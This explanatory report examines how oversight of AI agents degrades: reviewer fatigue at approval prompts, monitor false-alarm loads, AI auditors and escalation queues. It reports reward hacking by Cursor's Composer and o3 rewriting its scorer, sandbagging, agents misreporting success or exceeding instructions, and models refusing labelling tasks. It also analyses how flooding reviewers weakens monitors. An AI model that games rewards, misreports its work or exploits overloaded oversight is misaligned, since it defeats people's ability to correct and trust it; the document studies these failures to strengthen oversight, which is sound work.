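Other fatigue curves change how good the guard must be. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to divide image-classification tasks between an AI system and a simulated person. The person's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls to 70%.

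Anthropic found that people refused dangerous commands less often after seeing many permission prompts. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the table, this decline is a single drop after 50 requests.

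| Fatigue curve | Average reliability over 80 requests | Average reliability over 125 requests | Dangerous actions the guard must include in the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatigue | 100% | 100% | Sending fewer is never safer |
| *Oversight Has a Capacity*, capacity of 25 | 64.5% | 48.5% | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, mild example | 87% | 81% | 93% |
| Anthropic's testers, simplified | 12.5% | 9.8% | 78% |

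The general pattern therefore holds almost as well with the measured decline as with the assumed one. However, the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. Fatigue made the testers worse, but most of their misses had some other cause. At their level of reliability, a perfect guard that cut the requests from 125 to 80 would raise the share of dangerous actions caught from 9.8% to only 12.5%.

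The experiment is a limited measure of fatigue. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points instead of following individuals. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own.

### Approvals keep pace while scrutiny falls

Suppose a reviewer can decide ten cases an hour, receives eight, and tires as the model assumes, with a capacity of 25. After about three hours the reviewer starts to miss faults, and after about eight hours only one review in five would catch one. Throughput is still eight decisions an hour, but goodput has fallen from eight to 1.6. The queue has not grown, so a manager who watches its length and the number of approvals would see nothing wrong.

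The approval rate isn't much more informative. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and a reviewer who approves everything approves 100%. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, and Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode gave 93%. Anthropic infers that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone cannot establish this, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, since the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They evidently still use their judgement when the agent asks about the work as a whole, although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they think it is dangerous.

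Confidence can be just as misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In another two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the fault. In the remaining two, the code was correct. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

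Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they looked for problems beyond running the required checks, but in 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

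One task asked for a program that adds up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who tested a cancelled charge would have seen a correct total, while one who tested a charge with an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance where there should have been zero. Both would have scored the same if oversight were measured by the number of tests.

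Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewing would have caught more defects.

These participants had only six tasks, so they were not flooded with requests. Scrutiny can evidently fail without overload, and a gate with few requests may still catch little. Overload is a separate danger, and someone could exploit it by flooding reviewers with requests.

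### Whether scrutiny returns when requests fall

A gate would be metastable if a busy period lowered scrutiny and some feedback kept it low after request volume returned to normal. The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* cannot show this because its count of requests only rises, its reviewer never rests, and the reviewer's mistakes don't affect how many requests the guard sends.

If tiredness were the only problem, rest would solve it. Zhang and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that reviewers don't recover at all within a session but recover fully overnight, so in their model a bad day at the gate has no effect on the next one.

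Habit appears to last longer. Researchers used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered between workdays, but not enough to offset the overall decline. Changing the look of the warnings made the decline much smaller.

Trust could supply the missing feedback. Reviewers who check less closely notice fewer faults, conclude that the agent is reliable, and check even less. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. They argue that severe failures may be too rare to close the gap. Their paper is a perspective piece without new measurements, but a hypothetical example shows how rare faults could let scrutiny lapse. Suppose a reviewer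 who finds a fault checks the next 20 requests carefully and then relaxes. If one request in ten is faulty, the reviewer has an 88% chance of finding another fault in those 20 and staying alert. If one in a hundred is faulty, the chance is only 18%, so reviewers would relax most easily with the most reliable agents.

Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar in a very small sample. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people. Across all task orders, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure, at 39% and 40%.

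The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that people get stuck. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, most reviewers at an approval gate lack this kind of feedback because they never learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

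Lost skill would be slower to reverse. Self-described Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In interviews before the experiment, one person said that letting AI write everything was making their coding skills "rusty". If years of approving code erode the ability to judge it, a month with fewer approval requests will not restore that ability. However, the experiment compared people with different skill levels and did not track anyone's skills over time.

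Settings can preserve a lapse in oversight without a feedback loop, just as the empty address record in the Amazon outage persisted without one. A rule that someone writes on a busy afternoon stays in force on quiet days. Many users who tire of prompts switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers nearly all of these rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts.

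None of these studies reduced the number of requests after a busy period and then measured whether people caught more faults. Habit, trust and lost skill could plausibly keep scrutiny low even after requests fall, but metastable failure at an approval gate is still a hypothesis.

### When approvals train the agent

A slower feedback loop could run through the agent's training. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from the fact that developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. A tired overseer may approve any plan that reads fluently. If developers count that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output makes faults harder to see, so the next approvals are even less careful. Developers can cause this without intending to, if they reward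 approval when it no longer means that someone has checked the work.

This loop would outlast a fall in requests because the changed model would remain in use. Rested reviewers would not fully solve the problem either, because they would see the same persuasive output. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence is stronger for some of its steps than for others.

| Step in the loop | What researchers or companies have observed |
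|---|---|
| Repeated requests make approvals less careful | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
| Developers train agents on users' reactions | The software company Cursor does this with its coding model |
| Training favours output that wins careless approval | Cursor's model exploited flaws in its rewards, but not the tiredness of its users |
| The new output makes people check less | No observation in coding agents |

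*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, provides the evidence for the second step. It describes how Cursor trains its model, Composer. The company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, so a change in users' habits could affect the model within a day.

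Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the rewards did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both faults. At an approval gate, the clarifying questions would have added to the reviewer's load.

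Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, because they are trying to get work done and will notice when the model fails. This only helps if users see the fault. Cursor also tracks whether the agent's edits stay in users' code, and in one comparison the newer model raised that measure by 2.28%. Users will soon remove an edit with an obvious bug, but one with a defect they don't notice may stay for months and count as a success.

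The loop could also run through the guard rather than the agent. As future work, *Oversight Has a Capacity* proposes adjusting the guard's threshold according to which actions reviewers always approve and which they always block. If reviewers approve everything late in the day, the guard could start to treat dangerous actions as routine and stop sending them for review. The proposal includes testing new rules before use. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want developers to compare approvals with independent measures of oversight quality, such as how often reviewers catch planted faults.

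### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic responded to careless approvals by making auto mode the default on several plans, so that its classifier replaces most of the approval prompts. Read-only actions and edits inside the user's project usually run without a check, and the classifier checks most other actions. Its fast first step errs towards blocking, and a second step reasons about whatever the first flags.

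The second step reduces false alarms but lets more real problems through. On 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

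The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, and it did no worse in long sessions than in short ones. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Letting either the classifier or the tester veto a command would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have required a prompt for every command.

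That comparison applies to people who review the way these testers did. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

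## Automated monitors that can flag more than people can check

An automated monitor usually reads an agent's work afterwards and passes on only what looks wrong, so people see far fewer cases than at an approval gate. But almost everything it reads is harmless, and when agents take millions of actions, a false-positive rate that looks excellent in a test can produce more flags than any team could check.

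### About seven alerts a day at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. It read everything an agent saw and did, including the agent's written reasoning, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. In five months it read tens of millions of trajectories, the records of agents' work, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, which members of a safety team and a security team reviewed. Many of these conversations came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

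A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Reviewing them would take 70 minutes a day at ten minutes each, and two people could keep up even at two hours each. Some days may have been busier, since a round of deliberate tests probably produces alerts in bunches, but the published record shows no sign of an overloaded queue.

OpenAI also gave a figure of 30 minutes, which two sources describe differently. An OpenAI employee who worked on the monitor wrote that higher-severity cases go to human review within 30 minutes. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) describes it as the time the monitor takes to review a finished interaction. The two accounts are compatible, because a case can reach a person only after the monitor has read it. In both, the 30 minutes end when the case joins the reviewers' queue, so they don't include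 any wait for a decision.

The low number of alerts also puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If the monitor read at least ten million trajectories, its false-positive rate at the moderate level was at most about 0.01%, even if every moderate alert was false. The monitor's detection rate is harder to judge. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees probably report mostly obvious cases.

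By late October 2026, OpenAI was also monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If this multiplied the monitored volume by ten and the alert rate stayed the same, reviewers would receive about 70 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, those would take nearly 12 hours to review.

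The alert rate depends on which model is doing the work, so it may well change. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching models could therefore halve or double the reviewers' load.

*AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reported that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data, after it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by AI agents. This figure is the cost of reconstructing what the agents had done, not a measure of how many alerts arrive each day. A real incident can therefore create far more work than a false alarm, which takes a few minutes to dismiss. If the same people handle both, an investigation could trigger an overload of the alert queue.

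### Why most flags are false when misconduct is rare

The base rate is the share of all cases that really are bad. With N cases, a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the monitor's output is:

flags = N × b × d + N × (1 − b) × f

The first term counts the real problems the monitor catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Suppose agents take ten million actions and 1,000 are bad, a base rate of one in 10,000. A monitor that detects 90% of bad actions catches 900. If it also flags 1% of harmless actions, it adds 99,990 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The table shows how the total changes with the false-positive rate, assuming each review takes ten minutes.

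| False-positive rate | Flags | Share of flags that are correct | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,900 | 0.9% | 16,800 |
| 0.1% | about 10,900 | 8% | 1,820 |
| 0.01% | about 1,900 | 47% | 320 |
| 0.001% | about 1,000 | 90% | 170 |

A person who works 37 hours a week has about 800 hours in five months. If the ten million actions happened over that period, the 1% monitor would keep 21 reviewers busy full time. The 0.01% monitor would take less than half of one reviewer's time.

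Catching more bad actions adds little to this workload as long as the false-positive rate doesn't rise. A monitor that caught every bad action would catch only 100 more than the one in the example, and reviewing those extra flags would take 17 hours. In practice, the false-positive rate usually does rise, because the simplest way to catch more is to also flag behaviour that is less suspicious.

A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. A monitor that flags 0.1% of harmless actions has almost a 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless session of 100 actions, if its errors are independent. A company that tests its monitor on single actions but sends people whole sessions to review could underestimate the share of work the monitor will flag by a factor of nearly 100.

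### Why a small test hides the problem

Test designers usually include many bad cases because they need them to measure detection. On a test of 500 bad actions and 500 harmless ones, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 450 of the bad actions and five of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. In the example above, less than 1% of the same monitor's flags are correct, because bad actions make up a much smaller share of the cases it reads.

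Five hundred harmless cases are also too few to measure a low false-positive rate. A monitor with a rate of 0.1% has a 61% chance of raising no false alarms in 500 cases. As a rule of thumb, a perfect score on n harmless cases shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/n. For 500 cases that limit is 0.6%, which would allow up to 60,000 false alarms in ten million harmless actions. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

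When defects are rare, an ordinary sample of traffic contains too few to measure a monitor's detection rate reliably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A sample of 100 items would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items measures detection better, but the tester must reweight the results to match real traffic.

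The two rates therefore require different tests. The company can measure the detection rate on a collection of known bad cases. To measure the false-positive rate, it can run the monitor on ordinary traffic for a while and have people check a sample of the flags before anyone depends on them. If bad actions are as rare as one in 10,000 and the false-positive rate is 0.1% or more, the share of traffic that the monitor flags is already close to that rate. OpenAI's October account fits this division, listing tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks separately from audits of current internal traffic.

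Even a large sample of ordinary traffic can give a misleading false-alarm rate if the traffic later changes, because some harmless cases look more suspicious than others. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studies monitors for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. It counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and its main target allows a monitor to flag up to 20% of honest failures. The paper concludes that a more capable monitor is better at telling hacking from honest failure.

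Suppose a monitor flags 20% of honest failures and no successes. If agents fail at 5% of their tasks, its overall false-positive rate is about 1%. If a broken software tool doubled the failure rate to 10%, false alarms would also double, even though no agent had behaved worse. Reviewers would face a surge just when engineers were busy repairing the tool.

### What AI auditors found in agents' logs

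Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well current models do this work. They used transcripts that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected from leading models working on its test tasks. People had labelled some of these transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's earlier test with two of its original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second set of records, which described risky actions that agents had taken for real users.

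At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and every auditor flagged this as cheating. The sandbagging figure is less certain because researchers usually produce examples of sandbagging by telling a model to do badly and then deleting the instruction from the record of its reasoning.

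*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' news summary of the study, reports about 98% detection of reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends on the base rate. An auditor with 98% detection and a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if about 3% of the logs contained misbehaviour. The next table applies the same auditor to other base rates.

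| Share of logs that contain misbehaviour | False alarms for each real catch | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 69% |
| 3.3% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 510 | 0.2% |

The 2% row is realistic for one common fault. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent, for example, reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one. Sabotage is presumably much rarer, so a monitor for it would be closer to the last row. With a false-positive rate of 5%, ten million logs would produce about half a million false alarms, which would take about 83,000 hours to review.

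Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not a feasible choice where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. An estimate needs much less human work because nobody has to investigate each flag. If both error rates are known:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

When the auditor above flags 7% of logs, about 2.2% of all logs contain misbehaviour. Estimating the true share this way also fails when misbehaviour is very rare. If the real false-positive rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the estimate would be wrong by about 0.1 percentage points. That error hardly matters when the true share is about 2%, but it is ten times the true share when only one log in 10,000 contains misbehaviour.

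Two of the strongest models available, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the original so their results would be comparable with METR's. A company that switched its monitor to a newer model without checking for refusals could lose most of its reviewing capacity in a day.

### Automated filters before the human queue

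A company can have a second model check the first model's flags instead of hiring 21 reviewers. Suppose the second model dismisses 99% of the false alarms in the 1% example and keeps 95% of the real problems. People would then receive about 1,900 flags instead of 100,900, and the share of bad actions that reach them would fall only from 90% to 85.5%. The investigative agent and the automated investigation in OpenAI's system are stages of this kind.

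The gain depends on the second model not repeating the first one's mistakes. If both flag the same harmless behaviour, and the second dismisses only 90% of the false alarms, people receive almost 11,000 flags. Models that investigate can also miss real problems. METR used AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by a swarm of AI agents. In a passage of its report that Hall and Thompson quote, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

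*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured the effect of using a lightweight filter to select which actions an AI auditor examines. The auditor labels each action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the whole trace, the record of what the agent did. In the tuned version, a language model adjusted the filter's rules and the auditor's instructions together over several rounds.

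| Set-up | Unsafe traces detected | Safe traces flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor without a filter | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned filter | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned filter | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The untuned filter saved some computing but missed more than half of the unsafe traces that the auditor alone had caught, and it did not reduce false alarms. The tuned filter halved the false alarms and cut the computing by more than two-thirds, but it lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. A false-alarm rate of 5.9% would still mean 590,000 false alarms in ten million safe traces. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer, because the test traces include many attacks and tempting situations.

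Automated reviewers also have limited capacity. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. It repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text its analysis agents could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The analysis cost about $400,000. A company can buy computing faster than it can train reviewers, but until it buys more, flags will wait for an overloaded model as they would for a person.

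### When overload reaches the monitor's training data

A flood of false alarms could become metastable if it made the monitor worse. In the suspected loop, overloaded staff raise the monitor's threshold for flagging or stop labelling flags properly, engineers then tune the monitor on the poorer labels, and its errors grow.

Raising the threshold works as load shedding. It shortens the queue, so it cannot sustain an overload by itself, but it makes the monitor miss more problems. Hall and Thompson's results show the same trade-off, since the harder they tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms they had to accept. A higher threshold may also stay in force after the surge, like the broad permission rules that Claude Code users write.

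Poor labels can make the queue shorter or longer. If hurried reviewers dismiss real problems as harmless, the monitor would learn to ignore them, as could a guard that learns from approvals. The queue would then shrink while the monitor got worse. But if reviewers confirm the few real problems and leave the rest of the queue unlabelled, the engineers have few examples of harmless work that looks suspicious. A monitor trained on such data could raise more false alarms, and only this version of the loop adds to the reviewers' load.

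An experiment at Anthropic supports part of that last step. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and find behaviours the researchers had planted in them. Under the first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but keeping false positives low still required training on models with nothing planted in them. In the best version, these models made up half of the training, and the auditor's score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%. Rosu and Wang varied the share of harmless cases on purpose, so their result shows that such cases matter but not that overloaded staff fail to supply them. Their auditor also interviews models instead of reading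 logs.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* showed that tuning a filter can greatly change both of its error rates, but it did not test how quickly wrong labels would undo the improvement. Evidence from approval gates supports the first step of the loop, in which staff under pressure lower their standards, but applying it to teams that label monitors' flags is an inference.

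An invented example shows what the whole loop would require. A monitor reads 67,000 trajectories a day, of which about seven are bad, and it catches six of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it raises about 73 flags a day, and the team can label 100. Engineers retrain it every two weeks on the latest labels. The new version's false-positive rate is 0.1% if the team has labelled at least 80% of the flags, and 0.2% otherwise.

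In an ordinary fortnight the team labels every flag and the monitor stays accurate. Then traffic doubles for two weeks. About 145 flags arrive each day, the team labels only 69% of them, and the next version of the monitor has the higher error rate. When traffic returns to normal, this version still raises about 139 flags a day. The team can label only 72% of them, which is too few to make the following version any better. The team therefore stays overloaded at a volume of traffic it used to handle with more than a quarter of its capacity to spare.

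The result depends on the assumed cutoff. If 70% of the labels were enough, the team would meet the cutoff as soon as traffic returned to normal, and the next version would recover. The result also depends on regular retraining. A general-purpose model that follows written instructions, like the one OpenAI used in March, does not learn from verdicts unless engineers train it on them. With such a model, the loop would run through the people who revise the instructions, which is slower and gives them a chance to notice that the labels have changed.

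A manager might not notice from the usual statistics that exhausted reviewers are marking every flag as harmless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, although their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Two such reviewers would look just as consistent. To catch the problem, the manager would have to compare a sample of their labels with careful reviews by someone who is not working through the backlog.

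A company can save a working version of a monitor and restore it later, which it cannot do with tired people. In the example, restoring that version would immediately cut the flags from 139 a day to 73, few enough for the team to label them all. Engineers could also prevent the surge from affecting the monitor by stopping retraining whenever the labelled share falls below the cutoff. Extra reviewers would help too, since the next version would recover if the team labelled only 12 more flags a day.

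## An escalation path with a deadline

When a reviewer cannot settle a case and passes it to someone with more authority, the answer usually has to arrive by a deadline. *SARC* gives the example of an AI agent that places a company's purchase orders. Software holds any order of €50,000 or more for a manager to approve, refuse or change. If nobody has decided after 600 seconds, the software refuses the order.

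*SARC* treats the 600 seconds as the order's reversibility window. Nothing has happened yet that would need undoing, so the company chooses the window's length and could double it if managers were slow. A company has less freedom when its agent has already acted, as with the deleted database and its 24-hour backups.

### Five operators and a 15-minute window

*SARC* models the people who answer escalations as c operators who share one queue. Cases arrive at a rate of λ an hour and each operator decides μ an hour, with random variation in both. The chance that a new case has to wait comes from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing:

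chance of waiting = T / (S + T)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c − 1)/(c − 1)!

T = a^c / (c! × (1 − ρ))

Here a is λ / μ, the number of operators the work would keep busy, and ρ is the utilisation, a / c. The average wait and the share of late cases follow from it:

average wait = chance of waiting / (cμ − λ)

share of cases that wait longer than t = chance of waiting × e^(−(cμ − λ) × t)

Suppose five operators each handle six cases an hour, so a review takes ten minutes on average and the team can decide 30 cases an hour. With 24 arrivals an hour, a is 4, S is 34.3 and T is 42.7, so 55% of cases wait. The team has spare capacity of six cases an hour, and dividing 0.55 by six gives an average wait of about 0.092 hours, or 5.5 minutes. The table adds a reversibility window of 15 minutes.

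| Escalations per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Cases still waiting after 15 minutes | Cases still undecided after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 60% | 1.2 minutes | 1% | 26% |
| 24 | 80% | 5.5 minutes | 12% | 41% |
| 27 | 90% | 15 minutes | 36% | 60% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 35 minutes | 60% | 77% |

*SARC* tests whether the average wait is shorter than the window, and this team passes at any rate up to just under 27 cases an hour. At that rate, more than a third of cases would still be waiting when the window closed, but the average would stay within the window because many other cases don't wait at all. It is safer to limit the share of late cases, and a limit of about 1% would allow this team only 18 cases an hour.

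The average wait also excludes the review. If review times vary as the model assumes, 22% of reviews take longer than 15 minutes even when they start immediately. The last column of the table therefore shows the time until a decision, which matters more for stopping an action. With *SARC*'s window of 600 seconds and 24 purchase orders arriving an hour, 57% would time out before these five operators reached a decision.

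*SARC* points out that whoever writes the escalation rule also sets the operators' workload, so a company can't choose the rule and the staffing separately. It also recommends agents that take the rules into account and avoid proposing actions that need approval. If such agents halved the load from 28.5 cases an hour, the share of cases still waiting after 15 minutes would fall from 60% to 0.2%.

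### What happens to a late case

If nobody has decided by the deadline, failing closed can mean either holding the action until someone does or refusing it, and the two affect the queue differently.

| Rule | The action | The case | Main danger under overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Goes ahead | Leaves the queue, or stays for a later check | The most unchecked actions when operators are busiest |
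| Fail closed by holding | Stays blocked | Stays in the queue | Work stops and the queue keeps growing |
| *SARC*'s default denial | Refused | Leaves the queue | Agents or users ask again |

*SARC* rejects failing open because it would make the escalation rule "a no-op under load". Under default denial, the software refuses any order the managers are too busy to review, which stops harmful orders but also blocks harmless ones.

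Removing late cases also shortens the queue, so operators reach more of the others in time. The 60% in the table assumes that operators work through every case, including those whose window has closed. If each case instead leaves the queue after waiting 15 minutes, about 7% expire at 28.5 cases an hour, according to a standard extension of the model for callers who hang up.

This gain can disappear if refused work comes back. In *SARC*'s algorithm, when an operator refuses an agent's action, the agent makes a new plan, which may also need approval. If an operator changes an order, the software checks the new version against all the rules again. As the algorithm is written, an order that a manager cuts from €70,000 to €60,000 would go straight back to the managers. A timeout instead ends the agent's whole run, and the work returns only if a user or another program restarts it.

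Restarts can create a sustaining loop. Suppose that each task needs five approvals in a row, that one timeout ends the task, and that users restart it from the beginning. Operators then have to repeat approvals they have already given. A rough calculation for the five operators, with late cases leaving the queue after 15 minutes, gives these results:

- If the tasks would need 18 approvals an hour without any timeouts, restarts raise the load only slightly, to a little over 18.
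- If a long surge pushes the same system above about 36 requests an hour, so many tasks time out that their restarts keep the load rising after the surge has ended.
- If the tasks would need 24 approvals an hour, the load never settles, even though Erlang C gives an average wait of only 5.5 minutes.

The system with 18 approvals an hour runs at 60% of capacity and is in the vulnerable state. Saving the approvals would break the loop, because a restarted task could resume at the step that timed out, and operators would decide each request only once.

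A stronger loop forms if late cases stay in the queue and also create new ones. This is the arrangement that van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, analyses for a single worker. A task that misses its deadline takes effect unchecked, creates α new tasks on average, and still uses up the worker's time. Once every task is late, the total load is the original load divided by 1 − α, so the overload lasts as long as:

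original load ≥ (1 − α) × capacity

If half of the late tasks lead to one new task each, α is 0.5 and the original load must fall below half of capacity. If α is 1 or more, late tasks create at least as many new tasks, and no cut in the original load is enough. Someone must then clear the queue or stop unchecked results from creating work. Van Rooyen expects the lasting overload to weaken as more expired work leaves the queue.

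In an experiment with α set to 0.5, a computer solved equations under real deadlines while the load slowly rose and then fell. In eight runs, it became overloaded when the load reached between 69% and 80% of capacity. It recovered only after the load had dropped to about 16%, because it first had to clear a backlog of up to 18,000 tasks. Van Rooyen built the feedback into the experiment, so the results show how strongly such feedback can keep a queue overloaded, but not that any escalation path has it.

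### When the model itself gets worse

So far the number of escalations has not depended on how well the AI system is working. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies the case where it does. A model drifts when the cases it handles no longer resemble those it was trained on, so outputs with the same confidence score contain more errors. A cautious company then wants people to check more of the model's output, so demand for reviewers rises along with the errors.

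In their model, each task arrives with a risk score s between 0 and 1. A controller knows the length of the queue, q, and whether the system is stable or drifting, θ. It either lets the AI system handle the task or escalates it to one of m reviewers. The best policy is to escalate when:

expected cost of an AI error(s, θ) ≥ cost of a review + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

V is the expected future cost from a given state, so the last two terms are the cost of making the queue one case longer. Wang and Rachev call this the shadow price of capacity. It acts as a penalty for delaying the other cases, and it rises as the queue gets longer.

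The policy amounts to a risk threshold that can rise or fall. Wang and Rachev prove that it rises as the queue grows, so reviewers see only the riskier tasks. Like raising a monitor's threshold, this reduces reviewers' load by letting the remaining tasks through unchecked.

The threshold falls during drift, which sends more tasks to reviewers. The proof of this relies on a strong condition, that drift raises the loss from an error, even on the least risky task, by at least as much as it raises the shadow price of reviewers' time. In the paper's simulation, an error on a task with a risk score of zero causes no loss, with or without drift. The condition therefore fails there if drift raises the shadow price at all, although the simulated threshold does fall.

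The simulation represents content moderation, with ten tasks arriving a minute and five reviewers who each decide 1.2 a minute. The penalty for an AI error is 50 × s² when the system is stable and 100 × s² during drift. Drift begins after 20 minutes on average and lasts five. Wang and Rachev compare their policy with a fixed threshold and with one that responds to the queue but ignores drift.

| Policy | Average total cost | Average number of tasks with reviewers | Severe error rate |
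|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

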